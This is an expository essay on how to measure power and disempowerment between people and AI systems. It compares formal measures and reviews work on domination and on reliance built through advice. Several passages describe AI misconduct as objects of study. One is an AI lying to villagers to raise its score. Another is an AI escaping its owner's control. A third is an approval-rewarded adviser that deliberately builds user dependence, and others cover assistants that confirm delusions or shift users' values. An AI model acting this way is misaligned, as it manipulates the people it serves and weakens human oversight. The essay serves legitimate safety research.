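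Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts with no view about what a person wants and gradually gives more weight to the goals the person seems to have. How closely it follows those goals would depend on how fast it learns and forgets. This approach could protect the couple's decision, but the AI would again have to infer people's goals, which is difficult. The approach could also give little weight to anything a person had stopped hoping for, so the AI could take those options away with little effect on the score.

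Individual power is the better main measure of the power gap if its list of goals is reasonably complete, and empowerment is a useful check on that list. If a person's empowerment falls while their individual power stays the same, they may have lost only options they had no use for, or they may have lost something that nobody thought to list. To find out, someone would have to identify the lost outcomes and ask the people affected whether they mind.

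## Comparing an AI's power with a person's

Measuring a power gap requires a score for each agent, but most of these measures describe one agent at a time. Heitzig and Potham define individual power only for humans. The AI in their framework has an objective but no list of possible goals, so giving it 2 bits in the four-outcome example means treating it like another person. This causes no problems in an example with four buttons, but measuring a real system requires a list of goals, a model of how the system behaves and a decision about what counts as part of it. Each of these choices can change the size of the gap, and some can change who has more power.

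### Subtracting and dividing

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Dividing them also requires that a score of zero mean no power at all. The table shows the difference and the ratio for the four-outcome example.

| Measure | Person | AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
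| Individual power | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| POWER minus the score for having no choice (1/2) | 1/6 | 3/10 | 0.13 | 1.8 |

The AI scores higher than the person in every row, but the size of its lead varies. The POWER gap of 0.13 depends on the scale of the rewards, and would be 13 if they ran from 0 to 100. The POWER ratio of 1.2 is misleading, and subtracting the score for having no choice from both the AI's score and the person's raises it to 1.8. Turner and colleagues did not need to settle how to measure the gap between two agents, because they use POWER to compare the states that one agent could move to.

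Ratios of bits, such as the 2 in the table, are unreliable too. An AI with 2,000 reachable outcomes has only 1.1 times as many bits as a person with 1,000. If the person can reach only one outcome, they have zero bits and the ratio is undefined. Applied here, the parity formula from the agricultural index would divide the gap by the AI's score, giving 50% for bits and 17% for POWER.

Whether the gap is growing can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that in one year a person goes from 10 reachable outcomes to 20, and an AI goes from 100 to 150. The gap grows from 90 to 130 when counted in outcomes, but it shrinks from 3.3 to 2.9 in bits and halves from 0.08 to 0.04 in POWER.

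### Whose goals to count

In the four-outcome example, no list of goals can put the person ahead if neither side makes mistakes, because the AI can bring about everything the person can. The list matters more when each side can do something the other can't. Tarsney compares two such positions, a veto and a boost, as options for a single agent, but a person could also have the veto while an AI has the boost. For example, a manager might be able to reject one of four plans, while a recommendation system can promote one.

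The veto leaves three outcomes equally likely, while the boost gives one outcome a chance of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table gives individual power with ζ = 2 and no discounting. Each side again acts while the other does nothing.

| Goals on the list | Person with the veto | AI with the boost | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get one particular outcome | −1.17 bits | 0 bits | AI, by 1.17 bits |
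| Get either of two particular outcomes | 1.42 bits | 1.42 bits | Neither |
| Avoid one particular outcome | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | Person, by 0.53 bits |

The rows differ only in their list of goals, yet the AI leads in the first row and the person leads in the last. Tarsney's construction works for any number of outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the AI's lead in the first row grows to 3.1 bits, while the person's lead in the last row shrinks to 0.03 bits. The right to veto one outcome is worth less when there are many alternatives, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on people rejecting the occasional bad proposal.

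An analyst also has to decide whose goals to list. One option is to score each side on its own goals. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow this in principle, because individual power depends only on the chances of attaining the goals, not on which goals they are. But the two lists would have to distinguish outcomes in equal detail. If the person's list has one entry for finishing a report, and the AI's has a separate entry for each of 500 possible file names, the AI's score gains about 9 bits from that difference.

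Applying the AI's list to both sides avoids that problem but could show a huge gap in matters no person cares about. Applying a list of human goals to both sides seems best for most purposes, because people mainly want to know what an AI could do to the things they value. The list should include long-term goals, though, because an AI that gains access to more servers may not attain any ordinary human goal that day, but a year later it might be able to decide whether many of them are met.

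### Mistakes, speed and opponents

The gap also depends on how well the analyst assumes each side will act. The next table gives the gap in individual power for the four-outcome example, again with ζ = 2.

| | AI never errs | AI errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | 1 bit | 0.36 bits |
| Person errs one time in five | 1.64 bits | 1 bit |

Error rates cancel out only when they are equal for the person and the AI, so an analyst who watched ordinary people at work but tested the AI under ideal conditions could report a gap of 1.64 bits when the true gap was 1 bit.

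Speed has a similar effect, because individual power discounts goals that take longer to attain. Suppose a person and an AI can attain the same goals, but the AI needs one step for each and the person needs a hundred. With a discount rate of 0.99, the AI's individual power is about 2.9 bits higher. This gap is reasonable if the goals quickly lose their relevance, as when both are answering the same job advertisement, but it probably overstates the AI's advantage for a goal like learning the piano.

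Each side's score can also depend on how well the other side plays. Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners. Either could win by playing perfectly, because the other would play badly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both have a POWER of 1, although only one of them can win. If one player is an AI and becomes unbeatable, the person's POWER falls to 0 while the AI's stays at 1, so the gap grows from 0 to its maximum of 1.

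Stavrianos proves a general version of this. When the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, their POWER scores add up to more than that total unless everyone is playing as well as possible against the others. This happens because a mistake counts twice, once for the player who could have avoided it and once for the opponent who could exploit it. So two high scores may only mean that both sides are playing badly.

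### One copy, a fleet or a company

An AI system can run many copies of itself at once, so anyone measuring its power has to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose a thousand copies each control a separate four-outcome machine, which gives each copy 2 bits. Individual power in unrelated parts of life adds up, so the copies have 2,000 bits if they act as one agent, but only 2 if they all share a single machine.

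The fleet with 2,000 bits has 1,999 more than one person with two buttons. Compared with a thousand people who each have two buttons and act together, it has 1,000 more bits, or 1 per machine. Copies of one model may find it easier to act together than a thousand strangers would, so treating both sides as united groups could overstate the humans' power.

Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure a group's power by the goals its members can attain collectively (winning a strike might be one), but they don't develop the idea. They also suggest that their aggregate of everyone's individual power could help people reason about the balance between humanity and AI. The aggregate would need rescaling first, because it falls whenever the population grows. When ξ is 1, eight billion people with 10 bits each score about −23 bits. An AI with no choices at all would have 0 bits, so simple subtraction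 would put it about 23 bits ahead of humanity.

The AI may also be part of a company. A shop's chatbot might be able to send a few standard replies and give small refunds, while the customer can complain, buy elsewhere or sue. The chatbot alone is probably less powerful than the customer, but the shop probably isn't, since it has lawyers, customer records and the right to change the chatbot's rules.

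Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will gradually lose influence as firms and governments stop needing them. To measure that loss, it is usually better to score a company and its AI together. If the worry is that an AI might escape its owner's control, the AI and its copies need a separate score, because a combined score would not change if the AI took over decisions from its owner.

### Whether the gap matters

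Some would track the person's level of power instead of the gap, because the gap can close without the person gaining anything. In the four-outcome example, taking away the AI's buttons for C and D closes the gap but gives the person nothing. Taking away every button except the ones for A also closes it, and leaves neither side with any choice. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it also applies to the Gender Parity Index.

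Heitzig and Potham's objective includes human power but not the AI's, so it doesn't account for the gap between them. An AI pursuing this objective might inadvertently become more powerful than humans. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the AI can understand.

Suppose the research makes eight new outcomes possible, and the person understands how to bring about two of them. The person goes from two outcomes to four, a gain of 1 bit. The AI goes from four to twelve, a gain of 1.58 bits, so the gap widens even though both are better off. Heitzig and Potham call it "debatable" whether an AI's gain in power is a problem when people gain power too. They also expect the AI to protect its own existence and functioning, which would make its lead harder to reverse.

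Their position is reasonable as long as the AI keeps helping. But the AI's lead in power could become dangerous if someone stole the system or a fault changed its objective. Heitzig and Potham's optional assumption that the AI might one day turn against people could correct for this, since the AI would then have a reason to treat its own lead as a risk.

The case for tracking the gap is that agents can conflict. Tarsney points out that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one has the power to get an outcome only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. How often this applies depends on how their goals are related. In one of Harris and Suo's experiments, a simulated human shared a three-by-three grid with an AI that had learned the best response to the human's behaviour. When the two always had identical goals, the human's POWER was highest with the AI in the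 central square, where the AI had the most options. When their goals were unrelated, the human's POWER was highest with the AI in a corner.

An AI's extra options can help or harm a person, depending on the AI's goals. Since nobody can yet reliably verify an AI system's goals, it would be risky to assume that its extra options are harmless.

### A contest for two flats

The four-outcome example does not show the effect of conflict, because each side acts while the other does nothing. Suppose instead that two flats are available in a crowded city, and each landlord picks one enquiry at random from those that arrive. A person has time to send ten enquiries, all to the same landlord. An investor's AI sends each landlord the same number of enquiries. The person has three possible goals: getting the first flat, getting the second, and staying put, which is always possible. With ζ = 2 and no discounting,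 the person's individual power is log₂(1 + 2*p*²), where *p* is their chance of getting whichever flat they try for.

| AI's enquiries to each landlord | Person's chance of getting the flat | Person's individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 0.58 bits |
| 90 | 10% | 0.03 bits |
| 990 | 1% | less than 0.001 bits |

The person can do exactly the same things in every row. Now suppose they get an assistant of their own and send 100 enquiries, ten times as many as before. Their chance of getting the flat rises from 10% to 53% if the investor's AI sends 90. If that AI also improves tenfold and sends 900, their chance drops back to 10%.

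The odds in this contest depend on the ratio of enquiries, so they stay the same even as the difference grows from 80 to 800. If the landlords auctioned the flat instead, it would go to the highest bidder, however small the lead. The right way to express a power gap therefore depends on how the parties settle their conflicts.

The contest also suggests a way to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. If the analyst calculates the person's level with the AI as an active rival, the result already includes the harm, so the analyst doesn't need to count the gap as a further harm. But that level reflects only what the AI is doing now. While the investor's AI stays out of the market, the person has 1.58 bits, and that figure doesn't show that their level could fall to 0.03 next week. The gap is useful mainly as a warning that such a fall is possible.

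Another option is to measure the possible loss of reward directly. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first acted against it for a single step. In one of their games, a player can earn 3 points with a move that lets its partner reduce the total to 0, or 2 points with a move that the partner can't reduce. The first move gives the partner 3 points of power over the player, and the second gives it none. A player that subtracts more than a third of a point of reward for each point of power its partner has over it will choose the safe move.

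This measure uses only the rewards of the agent at risk, so it doesn't need a unit that suits both agents. Li and Dennis designed it to train teams of AI agents that can survive the failure of one member, and agents trained this way gave each other less power in a simulated kitchen. As a measure of AI's power over people, its main weakness is that it considers only a single step, so an AI that needed a month of preparation to do serious harm could score close to zero.

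### Comparing companies, governments and the public

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would compare the power of the people and organisations that shape AI or live with its effects. It deliberately leaves out the power of AI systems themselves. The proposal starts with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society, which includes both the general public and campaigning organisations.

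The index would measure power over others, in Robert Dahl's sense, separately for each pair of groups. For a technology company's power over a university, the *bases* are the company's resources, such as money and computing power, and the *means* are the ways it uses them, such as funding research. The *scope* is the part of the university's behaviour that the company can affect, perhaps its choice of research topics. The *degree* is how much the company can raise the probability that the university makes a particular choice. The index would also record what the company gives up to exert this influence and what the university gives up by going along with it.

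Keeping these dimensions separate avoids some of the problems with subtraction. One group may have more money and another better legal powers, and the designers doubt that such advantages can always be compared on a single scale. They envisage a profile of each group, a set of scores for each pair and a written report, but they allow for combining the scores. They don't want every gap to close, because they think governments should have more power than companies to make laws.

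So far, the designers have produced a framework with the definition of power, the list of dimensions, the four groups and some example indicators. They describe this as the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building such indices. The proposal contains no final list of indicators, data set or scores. The designers conclude that the technology sector is gaining the most power, but they base this on general trends such as cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of highly capable models.

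The designers recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity is especially useful here because representatives of the public might otherwise defer to experts from companies and universities. Some indicators will still be crude. The designers give the example of estimating a group's influence on the political agenda by counting its press releases, although the count doesn't measure whether anyone listens.

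The choice of groups could also hide the losses that matter most. If campaigning organisations became more effective while ordinary people lost their bargaining power at work, the score for civil society might not change. If a company's AI agents made decisions its managers could no longer overrule, the index would probably still count those decisions as the company's power.

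## Options that depend on the AI's consent

Suppose the person in the four-outcome example has working buttons for A and B, and the AI agrees to produce C whenever they ask. The person can now get three outcomes instead of two, so their empowerment and individual power rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, and their POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4. A third button of their own would have raised these scores by the same amount, even though the person would keep the button and the AI can stop producing C at any time.

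The scores don't reflect this difference because each calculation treats the AI's present behaviour as a fixed part of the person's surroundings. Long before AI, philosophers argued over a similar question about whether someone with a kind master is free.

### The kindly master

*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) starts from Sen's view that a person can be free without making the choice themselves. Sen's example is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because the patient would have refused it, although they think it would improve the chances of recovery. The patient's preference still determines what happens. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant could make decisions for someone without reducing their freedom.

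Pettit argues that to be free, people must get what they want because they want it, and would have got something else if they had wanted that instead. Otherwise, prisoners could free themselves by learning to prefer prison. Sen explicitly accepts Pettit's condition.

Pettit adds that what people get must not depend on someone else's favour. If favour were enough, a servant with an interfering master could become free by learning to like him, flatter him or hide things from him. Pettit concedes that Sen never states this condition, but thinks Sen's argument about adapting to prison supports it just as well. With this condition added, Sen's view is close to Pettit's own *republican* idea of freedom as *non-domination*, which requires that nobody have the power to interfere with you at will, even if they would never use it.

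Pettit's later example is Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Qizilbash discusses this example at length in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. Nora's husband lets her do almost anything that their society allows a woman to do. He forbids her macaroons, but she can hide them in her skirts. In Pettit's view she is still not free, because her husband could become strict whenever he liked.

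Qizilbash reports that Sen resisted absorbing capability into the republican view and used three cases to explain why. In each case, a disabled woman can't leave her house without help. In the first nobody helps her, in the second volunteers always help her out of goodwill, and in the third she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On the republican view, she is unfree to go out in the first two cases. Sen thinks this misses something important, because with the volunteers she can go out whenever she wants.

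Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach could also distinguish the volunteers from the servants by counting self-respect as a functioning. If the woman's self-respect requires her not to depend on goodwill, she has a capability with the servants that she lacks with the volunteers. However, the result then depends on how she feels about being helped. If she were comfortable with the volunteers, the two cases would look the same again, even though the volunteers could still leave.

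Sen's point is strong if a measure must consist of a single figure, since counting the volunteers' help as zero would hide a large improvement in the woman's life. But a measure can include one figure for what she can do now and another for what she could do without the volunteers' goodwill.

### Needing more than one person's consent

In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) measures the freedom to do something as the probability of succeeding if one tries. In one example, a member of a group of four needs at least two of the others to consent. If each consents independently with 90% probability, the member has about a 97% chance of success. If they always consent, the chance is 100%, the same as for someone who needs nobody's permission. Braham therefore separates *success* (getting the outcome) from *power* (being able to force it).

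The example is also relevant to people who depend on AI. If all three of the others refuse, no single one of them prevents the action, because it would still fail if only that person agreed. Braham concludes that we should look for groups that can prevent an action, as well as individuals.

A person who uses three AI services can lose any one of them without losing any options if each service would be enough on its own. But if all three run on the same model, one fault or one company's decision could remove them all at once. A test of dependence should therefore withdraw all the systems that are likely to fail or refuse at the same time.

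### With the AI, without it and against it

The chance of attaining each goal depends partly on the AI's policy, so an analyst can test how much a person's individual power depends on the AI by recalculating it with a different policy. Heitzig and Potham don't propose this as a measure, but in their pause-button example the person has less power without the AI's help than with it.

Three policies are useful to compare: the AI's actual policy, a *withdrawn* policy under which the AI does nothing, and a *hostile* policy under which it does whatever would most reduce the person's individual power. The table applies them to three versions of the four-outcome example, with ζ = 2 and no discounting. In each version, the person can currently get A or B.

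| How the person gets A and B | Actual policy | AI withdrawn | AI hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons that the AI can't affect | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A button for A, while the AI produces B on request | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two buttons, which the AI could cause to give the wrong outcome half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |

In the second row, the person depends on the AI for one of their two outcomes, so their power falls from 1 bit to 0 if it stops helping. In the third row, they don't need the AI, but it could still harm them. Their power without the AI doesn't reflect this possible harm, so only the figure for a hostile AI measures domination in Pettit's sense.

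The first two columns also separate Sen's three cases. If the woman's possible goals are going out and staying at home, she has 0 bits in both columns when nobody helps her. With the volunteers she has 1 bit now and 0 if they leave. With the servants she has 1 bit in both columns, as long as they really can't refuse.

A person's measured power can rise even as they become more dependent on the AI. Suppose a person with buttons for A and B starts letting the AI produce B or C on request. Their own button for B then stops working from disuse. Their individual power under the actual policy rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, but their power without the AI falls from 1 bit to 0.

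The withdrawn figure doesn't show why the help might stop. The help could stop because of a power cut, which isn't a form of domination, or because the AI or its owner decides to withdraw it. The remedies also differ, since spare equipment protects people against a breakdown, but protection against refusal might require a contract, a law or a competing supplier.

People also adjust to losing a tool. Someone without their navigation app may get lost at first but manage well with a map a month later. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people respond to what the AI has done so far, not to a policy they haven't yet observed. An analyst would therefore need one figure for the period just after withdrawal and another for after people have had time to find substitutes.

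The hostile figure is harder to use because it can be low for almost everyone. For example, any passing driver could seriously harm a pedestrian. Pettit accepts that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. For an AI system, the calculation could include only the harm it could do with its current access before someone stopped it.

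### Planning for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham propose addressing options' dependence on the AI's consent within the AI's objective, by making the AI assume that it might break down or turn against people. The assumed chance of a breakdown at each step should be greater than 1 minus the AI's discount rate. With a discount rate of 0.99, that chance would be more than 1% per step, so the AI would expect to last fewer than 100 steps.

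Suppose the person chooses between A and B at every step, and the AI can either produce B on request or install a button for it. If the AI expects to work forever, both plans give the person 1 bit at every step, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it assumes a 2% chance of permanent breakdown per step, it becomes about 1.7 times as likely to install the button. (This takes ξ, η and ρ as 1, and the setting at which an extra bit makes an action twice as likely.)

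If the AI assumed that it might turn against people, it would also have a reason not to hold controls that a hostile version of itself could abuse.

These assumptions change the AI's behavior more effectively than an outside measurement does, because they affect every plan it makes. But they combine the person's present power and their power after a failure into one score, so a large enough benefit now can still outweigh the risk of dependence. They also rely on the AI's model of how people would manage without it. Separate figures for the actual, withdrawn and hostile policies would let outsiders see how much security a person had given up for a larger set of options.

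### When the options stay and the person changes

An AI can also change what people want without changing their options. Philosophers and economists say that someone has *adaptive preferences* when they have come to want only what they can get. In *A Doll's House*, for example, Nora tells her husband that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to.

Foster uses the case of Jill, a would-be engineer who becomes a teacher, to distinguish three kinds of interference. *Agenda manipulation* removes engineering from her options, *preference manipulation* changes what she wants, and *choice manipulation* means someone else decides for her. An AI careers adviser could do any of these by leaving engineering off the list, persuading her that she would hate it, or applying for teacher training on her behalf without asking.

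Foster follows Sen in separating the *opportunity* aspect of freedom (what people could get) from the *process* aspect (how the choice came about). Empowerment, POWER and individual power all measure opportunity. All three fall if the adviser removes engineering from Jill's options. POWER and individual power also fall if the adviser would apply for teacher training whatever she wanted. If it would have applied for whichever career she preferred, her preference still decides, as the unconscious patient's does. If the adviser changes her preference but leaves every career open, all three measures can stay the same.

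Even so, changes in what people want distort a measure that covers many possible goals less than they distort a satisfaction survey. Suppose an AI persuades the person with two buttons that B isn't worth having, then disconnects the button for B. The person now wants only A and still gets it, so a survey would find them fully satisfied. Their individual power falls from 1 bit to 0 when the button stops working, because B is still on the list of goals.

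This protection depends on an up-to-date model of the person's behaviour. If they have ignored B for years, they may no longer remember how to get it. Suppose they would now find the right button only half the time if they tried. Their individual power is then log₂(1² + 0.5²), or 0.32 bits, but an analyst using an old model would still report 1 bit. The analyst also should not rebuild the list of goals from what people currently want, because B would disappear from it.

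Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI maximising human power might mislead people about how others will behave. Suppose everyone in a fishing village would take too many fish unless they expected their neighbours to hold back. If the AI falsely told each family that the others were determined to hold back, the fish might survive and everyone could end up with more options. The score would improve, but only for as long as people believed the AI.

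Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own model of how they behave. The penalty would discourage lies and give the AI a reason to share what it knows. It wouldn't correct a false belief that the AI also held, or cover false beliefs about other things, such as whether a button works.

### Losing control to an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an AI that can only give advice can take away people's options over a long relationship, though not in a single exchange, where they are free to ignore it. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the person follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. They still go to the same places, but they have lost the habit of overruling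 the assistant.

In Oberman's model, a number ε between 0 and 1 gives the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. After each round, ε becomes

(1 − *d*) · ε + *k* · (1 − ε).

Here *d* is the rate at which reliance fades, and *k* is how strongly the latest message builds it. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high *k*.

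Oberman defines the person's power by the results they could guarantee whatever the AI said, and links this to Pettit's non-domination. This measure resembles individual power under the hostile policy, except that the AI can only send messages. In the main example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the AI, they would always do the hard task. If the AI might recommend the easy one, they can guarantee an average of only 1 − ε per round.

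Oberman also defines a *disempowerment index*. It starts with the value the person could have achieved without the AI at the outset, and subtracts the value they can expect now, given how the AI actually behaves. The index has three parts:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for benevolence.

*Displacement* is the damage already done to the person's situation. The *lost guarantee* is the difference between what they could achieve alone from that situation and what they can be sure of with the AI advising them. The *credit* is how much better the AI treats them than the worst treatment it could give them.

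Suppose the person follows the advice 40% of the time. If the AI always recommends the easy task, the lost guarantee is 0.4 per round and there is no credit, so the index is also 0.4. If it always recommends the hard task, the lost guarantee is still 0.4, but the credit is also 0.4, so the index is zero. Oberman comments that "kindness does not restore the guarantee". The index would be zero even if the person obeyed a benevolent AI completely, so it needs to be published alongside the lost guarantee.

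The main result concerns an AI rewarded for users' approval. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an AI more also rate it more highly. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now, but it raises approval in every later round. In the numerical example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 now and initially raises it by 0.01 in each later round, and the AI discounts each round by a factor of 0.95. The discounted gains add up to about 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and to about 0.102 over 15. The AI's best policy is therefore to answer helpfully throughout a 15-round session, but to start building reliance in a 16-round one.

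If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, an AI with these settings keeps building reliance until the person follows about 47% of its advice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it continues until they follow about 90%. An AI that is rewarded for approval and gives enough weight to future rewards will do this even if it doesn't seek power.

A safety check at launch would miss the problem. It might show that people ignore most of the advice, so no single message can do much harm. Every later message would also pass a test that compared its effect with how much people relied on the advice at the time, even as that reliance kept rising.

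Oberman finds that a fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee is lost, and that wiping the AI's influence often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. But neither measure undoes displacement. Suppose the AI recommends an irreversible step in every round, and a cap holds ε at 5%, so the person has a 5% chance of taking the step each round. After 50 rounds, the chance that they have taken it is about 92%.

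The theorem that more reliance means less power assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, which is realistic for a language model, and that people who don't follow the advice ignore it completely. Real people can use advice without following it. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can do this can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate the loss of power.

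The link between reliance and approval is also an assumption. Researchers have observed people deferring to chatbots in real conversations, but that alone doesn't show that deferring makes them more approving.

### Which losses the measures detect

Oberman's model leaves out the gradual loss of people's skills and any change in what they want. The table shows which of the other measures would detect these changes and two more direct ones. The table assumes that the list of goals is complete and the model of behaviour is up to date.

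| What happens | Satisfaction survey | Empowerment | Individual power, actual policy | Individual power, AI withdrawn or hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI disables an option the person no longer wants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI gains the ability to block an option but doesn't use it | No | No | No | Yes, if hostile |
| The person forgets how to do something the AI now does for them | No | No | No | Yes |
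| The AI changes what the person wants but leaves every option open | No | No | No | No |

A metric can detect the change in the last row by continuing to judge people's lives by the goals they had before they met the AI, as Oberman's index does. But people also change their goals for good reasons. If an AI tutor introduced a law student to chemistry and she happily switched to it, the switch would look like a loss when judged by her old goals.

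Another way is to ask people why they want what they want, as the agricultural index does. But someone an AI has thoroughly persuaded may sincerely answer that they are acting on their own values. In that case, better evidence would be records of what the AI told them, what it left out, and whether its developers had rewarded it for changing people's minds.

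## Measuring human power in deployed systems

Companies that run AI assistants already store records of what the assistants tell people. These records, along with usage logs, surveys and adoption figures, are the main current evidence about how much power people have when they live and work with AI. None of these sources is detailed enough to calculate empowerment, POWER or individual power for a person's whole life, so analysts have to measure something narrower that their data can support.

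### Conversation records

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they defined a kind of disempowerment that might be visible in one. People are *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

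One example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential over a patient who depends on the doctor's knowledge and prescriptions, even if the doctor never misuses that influence. The researchers rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

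| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

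Four more scales covered conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,233. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

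The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. A company's overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using its product.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people may not notice the harm or may never return to the chat to mention it.

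To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and conversations about personal problems will make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall.

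Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This somewhat supports Oberman's assumption that people who rely more on an AI also rate it more highly, although it doesn't show that reliance caused the approval. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs. Approval ratings may therefore reveal harm that people recognise, but they are little use for detecting harm that people don't notice.

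### How far to trust the ratings

To check Claude's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, since a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for every correct answer except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the model raises false alarms. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The scale for treating the AI as an authority wrongly flagged users who made the AI call *them* "Master". The Claude model that rates conversations may also miss a false belief that it shares with the Claude model in the conversation. The researchers present their results as a broad picture, not as precise rates, and they have published their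 prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis.

More accurate ratings would still not measure people's options. *Who's in Charge?* describes situational disempowerment as a matter of "outcomes, not capacities". By its definition, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is not disempowered. If the person in the four-outcome example lost the button for B, this measure wouldn't change. The paper also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person's individual power with the AI withdrawn would fall if reaching a destination were on the list of goals.

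The study covers a case that the option-based measures miss, in which an AI changes what people value while leaving all their options open. Conversation records are therefore a useful supplement to those measures but can't replace them.

The reliance scale comes closest to measuring what people could do without the AI. Its severe level covers people who seem unable to function without the AI, such as users who asked it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had rejected other support or had none. These people would probably lose the most if the service stopped. But someone who has gradually lost a skill has no reason to mention it in a chat, so even this scale will miss many cases.

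### Success rates in usage logs

A usage log can record what someone was trying to do and whether it happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such records to calculate a *satisfaction floor*, a lower bound on goal revelation (how much an observer can learn about the person's goal from what happens).

Suppose a shop's customer-service system handles eight goals, such as getting a refund, cancelling an order or changing an address. For each session, the log must record the customer's goal and which of the eight goals the session achieved. The calculation needs the success rate, *p*, and the average number of goals a session achieves, whether or not the customer wanted them.

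The second average is necessary because some successes are accidental. If a session achieves 1.2 of the eight goals on average, a goal picked at random has a 1.2/8 = 15% chance of being among them. Call this chance rate *q*. Goal revelation is then at least

*p* · log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This expression compares the real success rate with the rate that would result from shuffling the customers' goals among the sessions. If the two rates differ greatly, events must depend on what customers want. The true goal revelation may be higher than the expression's value, because the formula uses only whether each session achieved the customer's goal.

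With a success rate of 70%, the floor is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.15) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.85) ≈ 1.1 bits,

out of a possible 3 bits for eight goals. If the success rate drops to 50%, the floor drops to about 0.49 bits.

The formula treats all eight goals as equally common, so if most customers want refunds, the analyst should calculate both averages separately for each goal and then average across goals. Unlike the floor based on individual power, this floor doesn't require estimates of how customers would have done with goals they weren't pursuing. A few hundred sessions would be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50%, if the labels were right.

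The floor can mislead when success is worse than chance. If the system never achieved the customer's goal but achieved 1.2 others on average, the floor would be 0.23 bits, because an observer could rule some goals out. The interface with two swapped commands is a more extreme case. When each command works 90% of the time, swapping them raises the floor from 0.65 to 0.86 bits, although nobody then gets what they asked for. Anyone using the floor should check that the success rate is above the chance rate.

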